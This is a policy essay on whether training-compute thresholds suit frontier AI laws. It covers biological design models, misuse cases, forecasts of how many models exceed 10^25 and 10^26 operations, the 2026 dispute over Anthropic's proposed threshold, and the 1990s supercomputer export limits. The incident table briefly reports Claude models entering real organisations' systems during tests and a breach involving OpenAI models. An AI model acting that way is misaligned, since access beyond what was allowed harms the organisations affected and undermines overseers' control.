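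Descriptions of dangerous abilities can also fail to track risk. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for models that give "significant help" to people trying to make novel chemical or biological weapons. The company concedes that, read literally, this description already fits Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models, but it treats the wording as a poor proxy for the risk.

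### Equal compute and unequal risk

Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations by outside estimates, and training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 according to Meta. The two models got similar scores on common benchmarks in 2024, and both are above the European threshold. But OpenAI has not released GPT-4's weights, so it can block requests, close a criminal's account or withdraw the model. Meta has none of these controls over Llama because its weights are public. Llama is therefore riskier for deliberate misuse, although the difference in compute is small.

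DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula in the Commission's guidelines gives 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a tenth of Llama's total, yet DeepSeek-V3 matched Llama on general knowledge and beat it at mathematics. Both models are free to download, so their risks of misuse are probably similar, but the EU presumes that only Llama poses systemic risk.

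Risk also depends on how many people use a model. A habit of flattering users' harmful beliefs can do far more harm in a model with hundreds of millions of users than in one with a thousand. Usage figures would capture this better than training compute, though *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes that they may be difficult to collect. The compute used to run a model after training could also reflect how widely it is used, but *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference.

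### Biological models

Models trained on DNA or protein sequences are the hardest case for a single threshold, because they can be hazardous at a small fraction of a language model's compute. The largest version of Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Its training took an estimated 2.2 × 10^24 operations, about twice as many as the protein model ESM3 but well below the general thresholds in Europe and the United States.

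In September 2025, researchers announced that they had used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of these viruses worked in the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues describe this as the first genome-scale design by generative AI. The researchers started from smaller versions of Evo with seven billion parameters. The first Evo was trained on about 300 billion letters of DNA, which comes to roughly 1.3 × 10^22 operations, an eighth of the 10^23 threshold for biological models in the 2023 US executive order. The small Evo 2 was trained on 2.4 trillion letters, which puts it almost exactly at the threshold.

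Other hazardous tools are probably smaller still. In one early demonstration, researchers made trivial changes to a program for designing less toxic molecules so that it designed more toxic ones. The biological threshold would not have covered that program at any size, because it applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences.

These biological tools are also much less restricted than leading chatbots. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that judged 23% of the highest-performing biological tools to have high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, or about one in seven of all the tools assessed. A separate survey of 375 tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

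It is uncertain how much danger AI biological design tools add, because many of their designs fail and an attacker still needs equipment, materials and laboratory skill. General models may help with the skill. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments, and AI agents can now operate specialised biological tools for people who could not use them alone. The risk may therefore come from two models used together, such as a design tool far below every threshold and a chatbot that explains how to use it. A law based on the compute of each model separately cannot account for such a combination.

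A separate, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models covers ESM3 and the largest Evo 2, and reporting is a small burden for their developers. But the threshold misses the first Evo, and it selects models by compute, while the hazard depends heavily on the training data. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Another developer could include those viruses and train a far more hazardous model with the same amount of compute.

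*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a method for removing hazardous knowledge from a trained language model. The method lowered scores on a test of such knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity but left general abilities largely intact. The lower scores do not prove that the knowledge is gone for good, but the method may have changed the model's risk considerably while barely changing its training compute.

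A trigger based on training data would fit the hazard better. A law could cover models trained on the genomes of human pathogens, since developers know before training starts whether their data includes these, just as they know the planned compute. But anyone with an open model's weights can add the missing data afterwards, and a small amount of fine-tuning may be enough. The rule would therefore have to cover people who modify models as well as the original developers. Many of these modifiers are university laboratories doing legitimate research.

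### Incidents and misuse in 2025 and 2026

If compute tracked risk closely, the models behind serious incidents would mostly be above the legal thresholds. There is too little public information to tell whether they are. The table sorts five well-documented cases by what is known about the models.

| Case | Model | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that make fake nude images, still in use | Copies of DeepNude, a 2019 app based on the small image model pix2pix | No published total, but far below every threshold |
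| LAMEHUG, malware that Ukraine's cyber response team reported in July 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba | About 4 × 10^24, from Alibaba's figures for parameters and tokens |
| Intrusions in which AI did 80 to 90% of the work, reported by Anthropic in November 2025 | Claude | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic's models entering real organisations' systems during tests, disclosed in 2026 | Several Claude models | One was not a frontier model, according to Anthropic's witness in California, which suggests less than 10^26; no totals published |
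| The Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model | Undisclosed |

The models in the first two cases were below both 10^25 and 10^26. The undisclosed Claude and OpenAI models were probably above 10^25, since outside estimates put both companies' leading models there, but the public cannot tell whether they were above 10^26. No published figure shows that the model in any of the five cases was above the American threshold of 10^26.

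Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has claimed that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs left the Hugging Face breach unregulated, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures, so his claim is weak evidence about OpenAI's models. California's narrow definition of an incident would explain the lack of a report just as well.

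Published cases probably also understate the share of incidents that involve models below the thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their users' accounts and publish what they find, so misuse of their models tends to come to light. A criminal who runs a small open-weight model on a private computer leaves no account activity for a company to monitor. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) notes that reports of real attacks rarely disclose which model the attackers used.

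Puri, a researcher at RAND, also estimated how much computing power an attacker would need. He broke historical cases, including a botnet campaign around the Brexit vote and a scam that cost companies millions of dollars, into tasks such as writing posts or cloning a voice. He then measured the computation that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters needed for each task. Ten Nvidia V100 chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have provided more computing power than his highest estimate for any campaign. These figures are for running a model, not training one, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough to succeed.

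Lowering a training threshold far enough to cover small models that can be used in attacks would mostly affect the millions of people who use small models for harmless purposes. A limit on the computing power used for each task would have the same problem. Puri found that ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures or transcribing calls, took more computing power than any of the attacks he simulated, so a limit strict enough to stop the attacks would also stop that work.

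Frontier AI laws are mainly meant to prevent much worse events than these five cases, none of which came close to the casualties or damage that California's law counts as catastrophic. Fraud and fake images show that small models can enable a lot of ordinary crime, which is a good reason not to use compute thresholds against it. But such crimes are much weaker evidence about which models could cause a catastrophe.

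### Do new dangers appear first in the largest models?

Regulators may still have good reason to watch the largest models most closely, because unforeseen dangers are likely to appear there first. A capability test finds only the dangers its designers thought of, while a compute threshold does not require anyone to predict the danger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes compute limits as a way to pause AI development, rejects capability tests as the main trigger because they cannot account for every potential risk. Most of the exceptions above do not undermine this argument, which depends only on a tendency for new abilities to appear first in the largest models.

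Events in 2025 support a link between capability and risk. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any earlier model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent, as did Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. All were among their developers' most capable systems at the time. Earlier studies had found that AI gave novices little or no extra help with such work, but Bengio and colleagues describe a more recent study in which models without safeguards helped substantially.

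The same abilities then spread to open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best of these trail the best closed models by less than a year. Puri found that the model size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. If a new danger appears at the frontier first, a rule that covers frontier models could give governments several months to prepare before the danger becomes widespread. That is probably the best reason to keep a compute threshold, even though compute is a poor guide to the risk of individual models.

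However, companies do their most expensive safety testing on their flagship models, so they would tend to find dangers there first even if smaller models had them too. The most capable models are also not always above the legal threshold, as Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models showed. In the discussion that backslashN started, Vladimir_Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that newer methods have since cut the requirement about threefold. If both guesses are right, a new danger that appeared in Fable 5.0 could reappear within months in a model trained with no more than 10^26 operations.

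Regulators could check whether dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models by identifying the first model to show each ability and ranking it by training compute among its contemporaries. The case for watching the largest models would be strong if that first model usually ranked in the top ten or so, and weak if it often ranked far lower or if a training method produced the same harmful behavior in small models as in large ones.

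Biology already provides one exception to the link between training compute and risk, since the models behind the first working AI-written viral genomes were trained with about a thousandth of 10^26 operations or less. The Anthropic test incidents may be another, because a model outside the frontier category behaved much like the others. Ranking the remaining cases would require compute figures that developers mostly keep secret. California's incident form does not currently require the model's training compute, but the state could collect some of these figures by adding it.

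## Where to set the number and how to update it

Governments that want to monitor the largest models must set a compute threshold and keep it appropriate as chips and algorithms improve. Early advocates of compute thresholds were least confident in the fourth premise of their argument, that governments can do this.

### Three ways to choose

A lawmaker can set the threshold just above the compute used to train existing models. Senator Wiener defended a threshold of 10^26 operations this way in 2024, citing the safety record of smaller models. This exempts every model already on sale, but the safety record becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given performance falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a 2026 model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would perform like a model trained with about 3 × 10^27 operations using 2024 methods. No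 model that large existed in 2024, so the safety record from that year does not cover models that capable.

A regulator can instead find the first model with a worrying ability and set the threshold below the compute used to train it. Suppose that the first model able to help a novice make a biological weapon took 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler accept that techniques applied after pre-training can be worth five to twenty times the training compute, so the regulator divides by at least 5 to allow for people who improve a smaller model. If nobody will revise the law for a year, the sixfold gain in efficiency means dividing by 6 as well. The threshold is then about 3 × 10^24, well below the European one. This method also requires a figure that developers rarely publish. Anthropic, for example, has not said how much compute it used to train Claude Opus 4, which it released in 2025 with extra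 safeguards against its use in making such weapons.

The remaining method is to pick a sum of money that only large firms can spend on one model and convert it into operations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made an early conversion in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* in March 2024. He assumed that a developer gets 40% of an Nvidia H100 chip's peak speed and pays $2 an hour for each chip. A run of 10^26 operations then takes 34.7 million chip-hours and costs $69 million, and a run of 10^25 costs $6.9 million. Adding 50% for bugs and failed runs raised his estimates to $104 million and $10.4 million. The cost also depends on the hardware. On the older A100 chip, he estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $119 million before adding that margin.

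Clark reasoned that very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run but many had spent more than $10 million, so he predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected. His prediction has held up fairly well. In 2024 the European Commission spoke of a handful of companies, but by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted 12 developers above 10^25.

The costs have probably fallen since March 2024. The price trend that Heim and Koessler cite would cut Clark's figures by a factor of 2.5 by December 2026.

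| | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Clark's estimate, March 2024, chips only | $6.9 million | $69 million |
| The same with his margin for failed runs | $10.4 million | $104 million |
| Projected to December 2026, chips only | $2.8 million | $28 million |
| The same with his margin | $4.2 million | $42 million |

The lower two rows are projections from a trend. Rental prices also depend on demand, so the true costs may be higher. A developer's whole training budget is larger still. According to a 2025 California Legislature analysis of SB 53, companies reaching 10^26 were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train their most advanced models.

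If a threshold of 10^26 was meant to represent about $100 million, it would now have to be about 2.4 × 10^26 to represent the same amount. A law can avoid this conversion by setting its threshold in dollars. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold. It applies to developers that spent at least $100 million over the previous year and at least $5 million on one model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

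### How many models a fixed threshold covers

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of released models above several thresholds up to the end of 2028. They first estimated how fast the world's total computing power for AI will grow. One analysis estimated 3.4 times a year, while historical data for training alone gave 6.3 times. They weighted the lower figure three times as heavily as the higher one, which gave about 4.1 times a year. They call this weighting subjective.

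They then assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. The rest would go to running models, experiments and other work. The largest run each year would take between 5% and 50% of the training share. To divide the training share among models, they used Epoch AI's records of 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest, and about 9% went to models in the next factor of ten down. Finally, they ran the simulation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities and counted the models.

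The table gives their median forecasts, with the range that contains 90% of the simulations in brackets. The first three rows count all models released by the end of each year, and the last row counts only that year's new models.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
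| Above 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and the real counts fell inside their ranges every time. This is weaker support than they suggest, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. The end of 2024 is a better test. They forecast 23 models above 10^25 FLOP and Epoch AI had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest run by hand.

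Epoch AI's later counts also fit the forecast. In April 2025 it counted about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26, and by June it counted 33 above 10^25. At that pace, the total would have reached a little over 40 by the end of the year, close to the forecast of 45. The forecast for 10^26 looks slightly high. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts put only a few models above that threshold, which would be near the bottom of the forecast's range for the year.

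The figure of 24 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2026 now looks more doubtful, because Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models stayed below that amount. Anthropic says outsiders had overestimated its training compute, so Epoch AI's counts may also be too high.

The forecast could misstate a regulator's workload for other reasons. The database leaves out obscure models, so the forecast probably undercounts models far below the frontier. It covers only released models, while some laws also apply to models that a company uses internally. But the forecast could overstate the EU's workload, because the EU does not regulate a model that a company offers only in China and may treat some image and video generators as outside its rules for general-purpose models.

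### Too many models and too few

The way Kumar and Manning divide up compute explains why the counts keep accelerating. If models ten times smaller receive a tenth of the compute, there are about as many of them. Roughly 15 new models a year therefore appear in each factor of ten below the largest run, and

new models above the threshold in a year ≈ 15 × log10(largest run ÷ threshold)

If the compute used in the largest training run grows fourfold a year, its base-10 logarithm rises by 0.6 a year, and each year brings nine more new models than the last. The median forecasts for the 10^25 threshold follow this pattern closely, with 22 new models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

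Better algorithms have the opposite effect on the models that a regulator might worry about. The next table starts from a threshold of 10^26 and a largest run of 10^27, and assumes that each year the largest run grows fourfold and efficiency improves sixfold.

| Year | Largest run | New models above 10^26 | Compute needed to match the strongest model of year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 15 | 10^27 |
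| 1 | 4 × 10^27 | 24 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 33 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^28 | 42 | 4.6 × 10^24 |

By year 2 the regulator is notified of more than twice as many new models as at the start, most of them far behind the best. By then a developer can also match the strongest model of year 0 with less than a third of the threshold compute, without having to notify the regulator.

Whether to raise or lower the number depends on its purpose. A threshold that singles out the most advanced models has to rise about as fast as the largest training runs grow. One that marks a fixed level of danger has to fall as fast as efficiency improves. One that marks a fixed training cost has to rise as chips get cheaper, by about 40% a year on the trend Heim and Koessler cite.

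If three regulators had all started at 10^26 in March 2024 and each followed a different one of these rules, their thresholds would now be about 4.5 × 10^27 (following the frontier), 2.5 × 10^26 (following cost) and 7 × 10^23 (following danger). The last figure depends heavily on the estimated growth in algorithmic efficiency. At 2.7 times a year, the slowest rate Ho and colleagues found in their regressions, it would be about 6.5 × 10^24. Defences also improve, so the same ability may do less harm in three years than today, and a regulator might reasonably lower the threshold more slowly than algorithms improve.

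The laws differ in purpose. The EU's category covers models that match the most advanced, which implies a rising number as long as the largest runs keep growing. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* gives California's review the same aim, saying that the definition of a frontier developer should cover developers at the frontier. But a threshold that rises with the frontier would leave out weaker models that, according to the legislature's own findings, may one day be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the number to fall over time.

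A falling threshold eventually becomes impractical for the same reasons as a very low international cap, because it covers university laboratories and inspectors have trouble detecting small runs. The LessWrong user backslashN sees the trouble with detection as a serious problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. If strong models need less than 10^26 operations, someone with a smaller, unmonitored cluster may soon be able to train a dangerous one.

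### Who changes the number

California's legislature sets the compute figure, and a yearly review can only recommend changes. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no end date for these reviews. According to *From Veto to Victory*, a commentary by the law firm BCLP, the reviews keep the regulation current. They regularly prompt the legislature to consider changes, but it can ignore them.

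Even if lawmakers promptly pass a bill in 2027, on the timetable they followed for SB 53, the new figure will not apply until January 2028, 27 months after Newsom signed that law. On the sixfold estimate, the compute needed for a given level of performance will have fallen about 56-fold in that time.

BCLP also quotes the March 2025 draft of the state's expert report, which called for thresholds to be "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification". The vetoed SB 1047 came closer to that. According to the California Legislature's summary, its state agency would have updated the definition every year, and a board would have approved each change before it took effect.

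An agency can act faster than a legislature, but it may not. The AI Act obliges the European Commission to amend its 10^25 threshold when the state of the art requires it, and 16 months after the duties began the figure has not changed. Lawmakers also have a reason to keep the decision themselves, because an official who can lower the number can impose the law's duties on new companies without a vote. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by letting its official raise the thresholds but not lower them. That works if the number marks the frontier or a level of cost, but if it marks a level of danger, the official would need to be able to lower it.

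A formula in the law would update the threshold without anyone having to choose a new number. Kumar and Manning describe one in which the regulator would look up, say every three months, the existing model trained with the most compute. The law would then cover any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of that compute. They forecast that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which a small office could plan for.

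If the threshold moves with the largest training run, a company needs its rivals' compute totals to work out its own duties, and developers keep those totals secret. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, California's review has to aim for definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. A moving threshold meets neither requirement unless the regulator collects the totals and announces the threshold in advance. One very large run would also exempt other developers' smaller ones. If the largest run is 10^27 operations, the threshold becomes 10^26, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it, including some that advanced the frontier.

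If governments update their thresholds separately, developers could also face different definitions in different places. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, warns that five or ten more states with their own definitions would make compliance steadily harder, and suggests that all states follow the same national and international standards. New York and Illinois now share California's threshold of 10^26 operations. If California alone lowered its threshold, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could count as a frontier model there but not in the other two states.

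### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, according to IT之家. It has since asked for a lower number. In the framework Anthropic (2026) published in June, the duties would apply to any developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

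Anthropic says the scope reflects its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models". The 10^25 threshold is therefore based on danger, but the company does not show how it arrived at the figure. It adds that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

Anthropic's framework requires a laboratory to meet only one of the two financial conditions, so it would cover laboratories with rich investors and few sales, which SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act leave out. These laboratories would have the full set of duties, including publishing a safety plan and a risk report every six months, and having an independent evaluator review their work.

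These financial conditions mostly determine which companies are covered. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can easily afford a $3 million training run, so few such companies would stay below 10^25 for lack of money. The compute threshold mainly exempts companies that earn a lot from AI without training large models, such as a software firm that builds its products on another company's model.

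In October, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft also uses 10^25 and that a company spokesperson said it represents the June framework. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model could cause at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control.

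Safety advocates criticized the draft mostly for reasons other than its compute figure. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks that Anthropic's business interests won out over its safety concerns. The bill would override state laws on frontier AI, and it would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could make the rules stronger. That is an odd choice for a company that expects AI progress to accelerate, and it is hard to reconcile with the yearly agency review in the June framework. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

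David Sacks, by contrast, argued that the bill's threshold was too low. In October he wrote, under the title "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, 24/7 Wall St. reports. On 30 November, according to EconoTimes, he added that 10²⁵ is about a hundred times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations used to train leading models, so it would cover developers of much less capable systems.

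Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 77 models will have passed it by the end of 2026, about three times as many as will have passed 10^26. Sacks's warning about start-ups is weaker if the bill keeps the framework's financial conditions, because a start-up would be exempt until it earned $500 million a year from AI or spent $1 billion on research. Very few companies do either now, but more will as the industry grows, and he did say that the bill would reach most of Silicon Valley "eventually".

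Anthropic responded to the comparison with 10^27 four days later, with the disclosure about its 2026 models. Sam McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^26 can miss capable models, and that regulators should also look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. The disclosure shows that a model can use far less training compute than the largest run and still be among the strongest, so being far below 10^27 is a poor reason to exempt a model. This is consistent with Sacks's figure, since the largest runs in the industry may well be near 10^27.

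McCandlish also said that the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most other developers. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, which would put more of its models between 10^25 and 10^26, though he concedes he cannot see the rivals' figures. If he is right, the proposal goes against the company's immediate interest, which is a point in the proposal's favour. But the extra burden is probably modest, because a company already covered for its largest models would have a safety plan, security programme and outside evaluator in place, and each additional model would mainly add testing and documentation.

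Anthropic has other interests in the outcome. It can afford compliance more easily than a smaller competitor, and the federal law it drafted would replace state laws that may soon become stricter. It is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that it needs less compute than its rivals. These interests are a reason to want the totals for individual models, which Anthropic has not published, though they don't make the disclosed figures wrong.

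McCandlish's best-known example, the Hugging Face breach, is weak support for the change. Anthropic's June framework defines a critical safety incident almost exactly as California does, so the breach would arguably have gone unreported under a 10^25 threshold too. Hashim says the October draft has better provisions for models that escape containment.

The stronger argument for 10^25 is that efficient models already fall below 10^26, but they will soon fall below 10^25 too. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as estimated, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets only about 15 months of progress. If Congress enacted 10^25 in early 2027 without updating it, the threshold would be as outdated by mid-2028 as 10^26 is today.

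## A precedent: supercomputer export thresholds in the 1990s

The United States has tried to keep a computing threshold up to date before. In the 1980s and 1990s, companies needed the government's permission to sell a very fast computer to a country that might use it to design nuclear weapons, break codes or hunt submarines. From 1991, the government used a single number to define "very fast", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. Presidents raised that number seven times between 1994 and 2002, from 195 to 190,000, and in 2006 the government replaced the unit.

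### The metric

Under a 1984 agreement, the United States and Japan jointly controlled exports of about ten of the fastest computers, which they listed by name. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) recount in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense departments, that the two governments did not publish the terms and that manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary. In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a public definition of a supercomputer based on a speed of 160 million floating-point operations per second, the peak speed of the Cray-1, a 1970s machine. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list of names with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

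MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, was the unit of a measure called composite theoretical performance. Manufacturers calculated a computer's composite theoretical performance from its specifications, without running any program. The formula took the rate at which each processing element could perform operations, adjusted it for the length of the numbers involved, and combined the results for all the elements, with a small allowance for how fast data moved inside the machine.

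This measure had much the same appeal as training compute, since it was simple, outsiders could check it, and it applied to many kinds of hardware. But it measured how fast a computer could run, while training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. A computer at the 2002 threshold of 190,000 MTOPS would need about 17 million years to perform 10^26 operations.

### Country tiers and the exporter's duties

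In October 1995 President Bill Clinton announced a system that sorted countries into four tiers. Officials assigned each country to a tier based on its weapons programmes, export controls, relations with the United States and similar criteria. The rules took effect in January 1996.

| Tier | Examples | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada | Never |
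| 2 | South America, much of South-East Asia, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, or 2,000 for military and weapons-related buyers |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea | Always, and the government normally refused |

The exporter had to calculate the computer's MTOPS, find out who would use it and for what, and decide whether the sale needed a licence. For every computer above 2,000 MTOPS, it also had to record the shipping date, the buyer, any middlemen and the intended use. A licence could also carry conditions, such as limits on who could use the machine or inspections of its logs. The government issued 395 licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997, according to *Export Controls* (1998) by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office).

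For China and Russia, the higher threshold applied only if the buyer was civilian, and exporters often lacked the information to tell. After the change, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations and paid an $8.5 million fine. Congress responded in a defence act for fiscal year 1998, which required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Four government departments then had ten days to object, and if any did, the sale needed a licence.

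The act also required officials to check each of these computers after delivery. A visit could confirm where the machine was, but GAO found that it did not show what the owner was using it for. By January 2002, more than 700 checks were outstanding.

### Seven increases in eight years

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, gives the fullest timeline. The table combines this timeline with the Stanford study and GAO's reviews. From 1996 on, the figures are for Tier 3, the group of countries that included China and Russia.

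| Announced | Threshold in MTOPS | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Faster machines and new makers had outdated the list of names |
| Early 1994 | 1,500 | To promote exports; Washington wanted 2,000, but Japan did not agree |
| October 1995, in force January 1996 | 7,000 civilian; 2,000 military | Machines up to about 7,000 would soon be impossible to control |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian; 6,500 military | Rapid change in the computer industry |
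| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Faster mass-market processors expected within six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Computers of 26,000 MTOPS expected to be widely available in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Clinton saw no meaningful standard for such controls, but the law required him to keep them |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 processors expected to be widely available within months |

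Officials often explained the increases with little more than a remark that computers were getting faster. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), the rule for the February 2000 increase, gives its purpose as reflecting "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry". The bureau used the same phrase in October for the August increase.

Goodman and colleagues had advised reviewing the threshold at least once a year, because the government tended to wait until industry pressure forced it to act. The government then left the 7,000 figure in place for three and a half years, which is the long gap in the table between 1996 and 1999.

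The defence act slowed changes further. A higher threshold for notifying the Commerce Department could take effect only six months after the President justified it to Congress. An increase to 12,500 MTOPS, announced in February 2000, therefore took effect on 14 August. Sixteen days later the President announced that 12,500 was also too low, but the next threshold, 28,000, could not take effect until February 2001. By then Clinton had raised the licensing threshold to 85,000.

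### A floor and a ceiling

The Stanford study by Goodman and colleagues proposed a way to choose the threshold that did not depend on lobbying. It started from three premises: some important military problems require very fast computers, hostile countries are able to work on those problems, and the computers can be controlled. If all three hold, a sensible threshold lies between a floor and a ceiling.

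The floor is the speed of the fastest computer that governments cannot realistically keep from spreading. A machine is harder to control if it is small and cheap, if dealers have sold thousands, and if the owner can add processors without the manufacturer's help. The researchers assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale, when a second-hand market had developed. They cited examples such as Silicon Graphics' Challenge servers, which a customer could buy in a small version and expand later. The researchers put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995.

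The ceiling is the lowest speed above the floor at which important military work becomes possible. To find it, the researchers asked the people who did the work what the smallest adequate computer would be. One group of research applications, including acoustic sensor development, needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS. Another group, including battlefield surveillance and defending ships against cruise missiles, needed at least about 10,000. A threshold below the floor would burden exporters without stopping anyone from getting the computers, while one above the ceiling would allow exports of computers fast enough for important military work.

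The 7,000 MTOPS limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 was thus at the top of the defensible range. The 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers was below that range, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it.

GAO also criticised the study for lacking empirical evidence that computers below the floor were uncontrollable. The researchers had suggested, for instance, that a model became hard to track once somewhere between 200 and several thousand units were in use. The floor was therefore largely a judgement. They had also studied only American military applications, because the US government did not systematically collect data on how other countries used fast computers, so the ceiling rested on the assumption that Chinese or Russian engineers needed the same machines as Americans.

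Even so, the method showed why the rule would weaken. The researchers expected the floor to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, as ordinary processors improved. Nothing ensured that the ceiling would rise as fast. The computing power needed for a given military problem tends to fall as programmers find better algorithms, and military laboratories with limited budgets were moving their work to cheaper machines. The ceiling could rise only if someone developed new, more demanding applications.

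Goodman and Wolcott returned to the question with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) and concluded that the controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". It had become hard to find an application that was extremely important, that a hostile country would probably pursue effectively, and that export controls could seriously delay.

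By 2002, military computing needs no longer affected the export threshold. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), computers at or below the threshold of 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Defense Department's needs. Defense officials said they had chosen the figure based on the market and what they thought they could control. The threshold, originally meant to protect military secrets, had become an estimate of the fastest computer that would soon be common.

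### Ordinary processors and clusters

Until the early 1990s, supercomputers were usually rare machines with specially made parts. Manufacturers then began building fast computers from ordinary workstation processors, which improved quickly. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, and one of 6,100 was due that autumn. A computer with four of the new processors would reach about 24,000 MTOPS, more than the civilian threshold earlier that year. By 2004, McLoughlin and Fergusson report, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Many of these would have needed a licence for export to China five years earlier.

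Clusters of networked computers working together weakened the controls more, because the rule applied to individual machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that people had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold the President had just announced. No single component needed a licence. GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective and that raising the threshold alone would not fix it.

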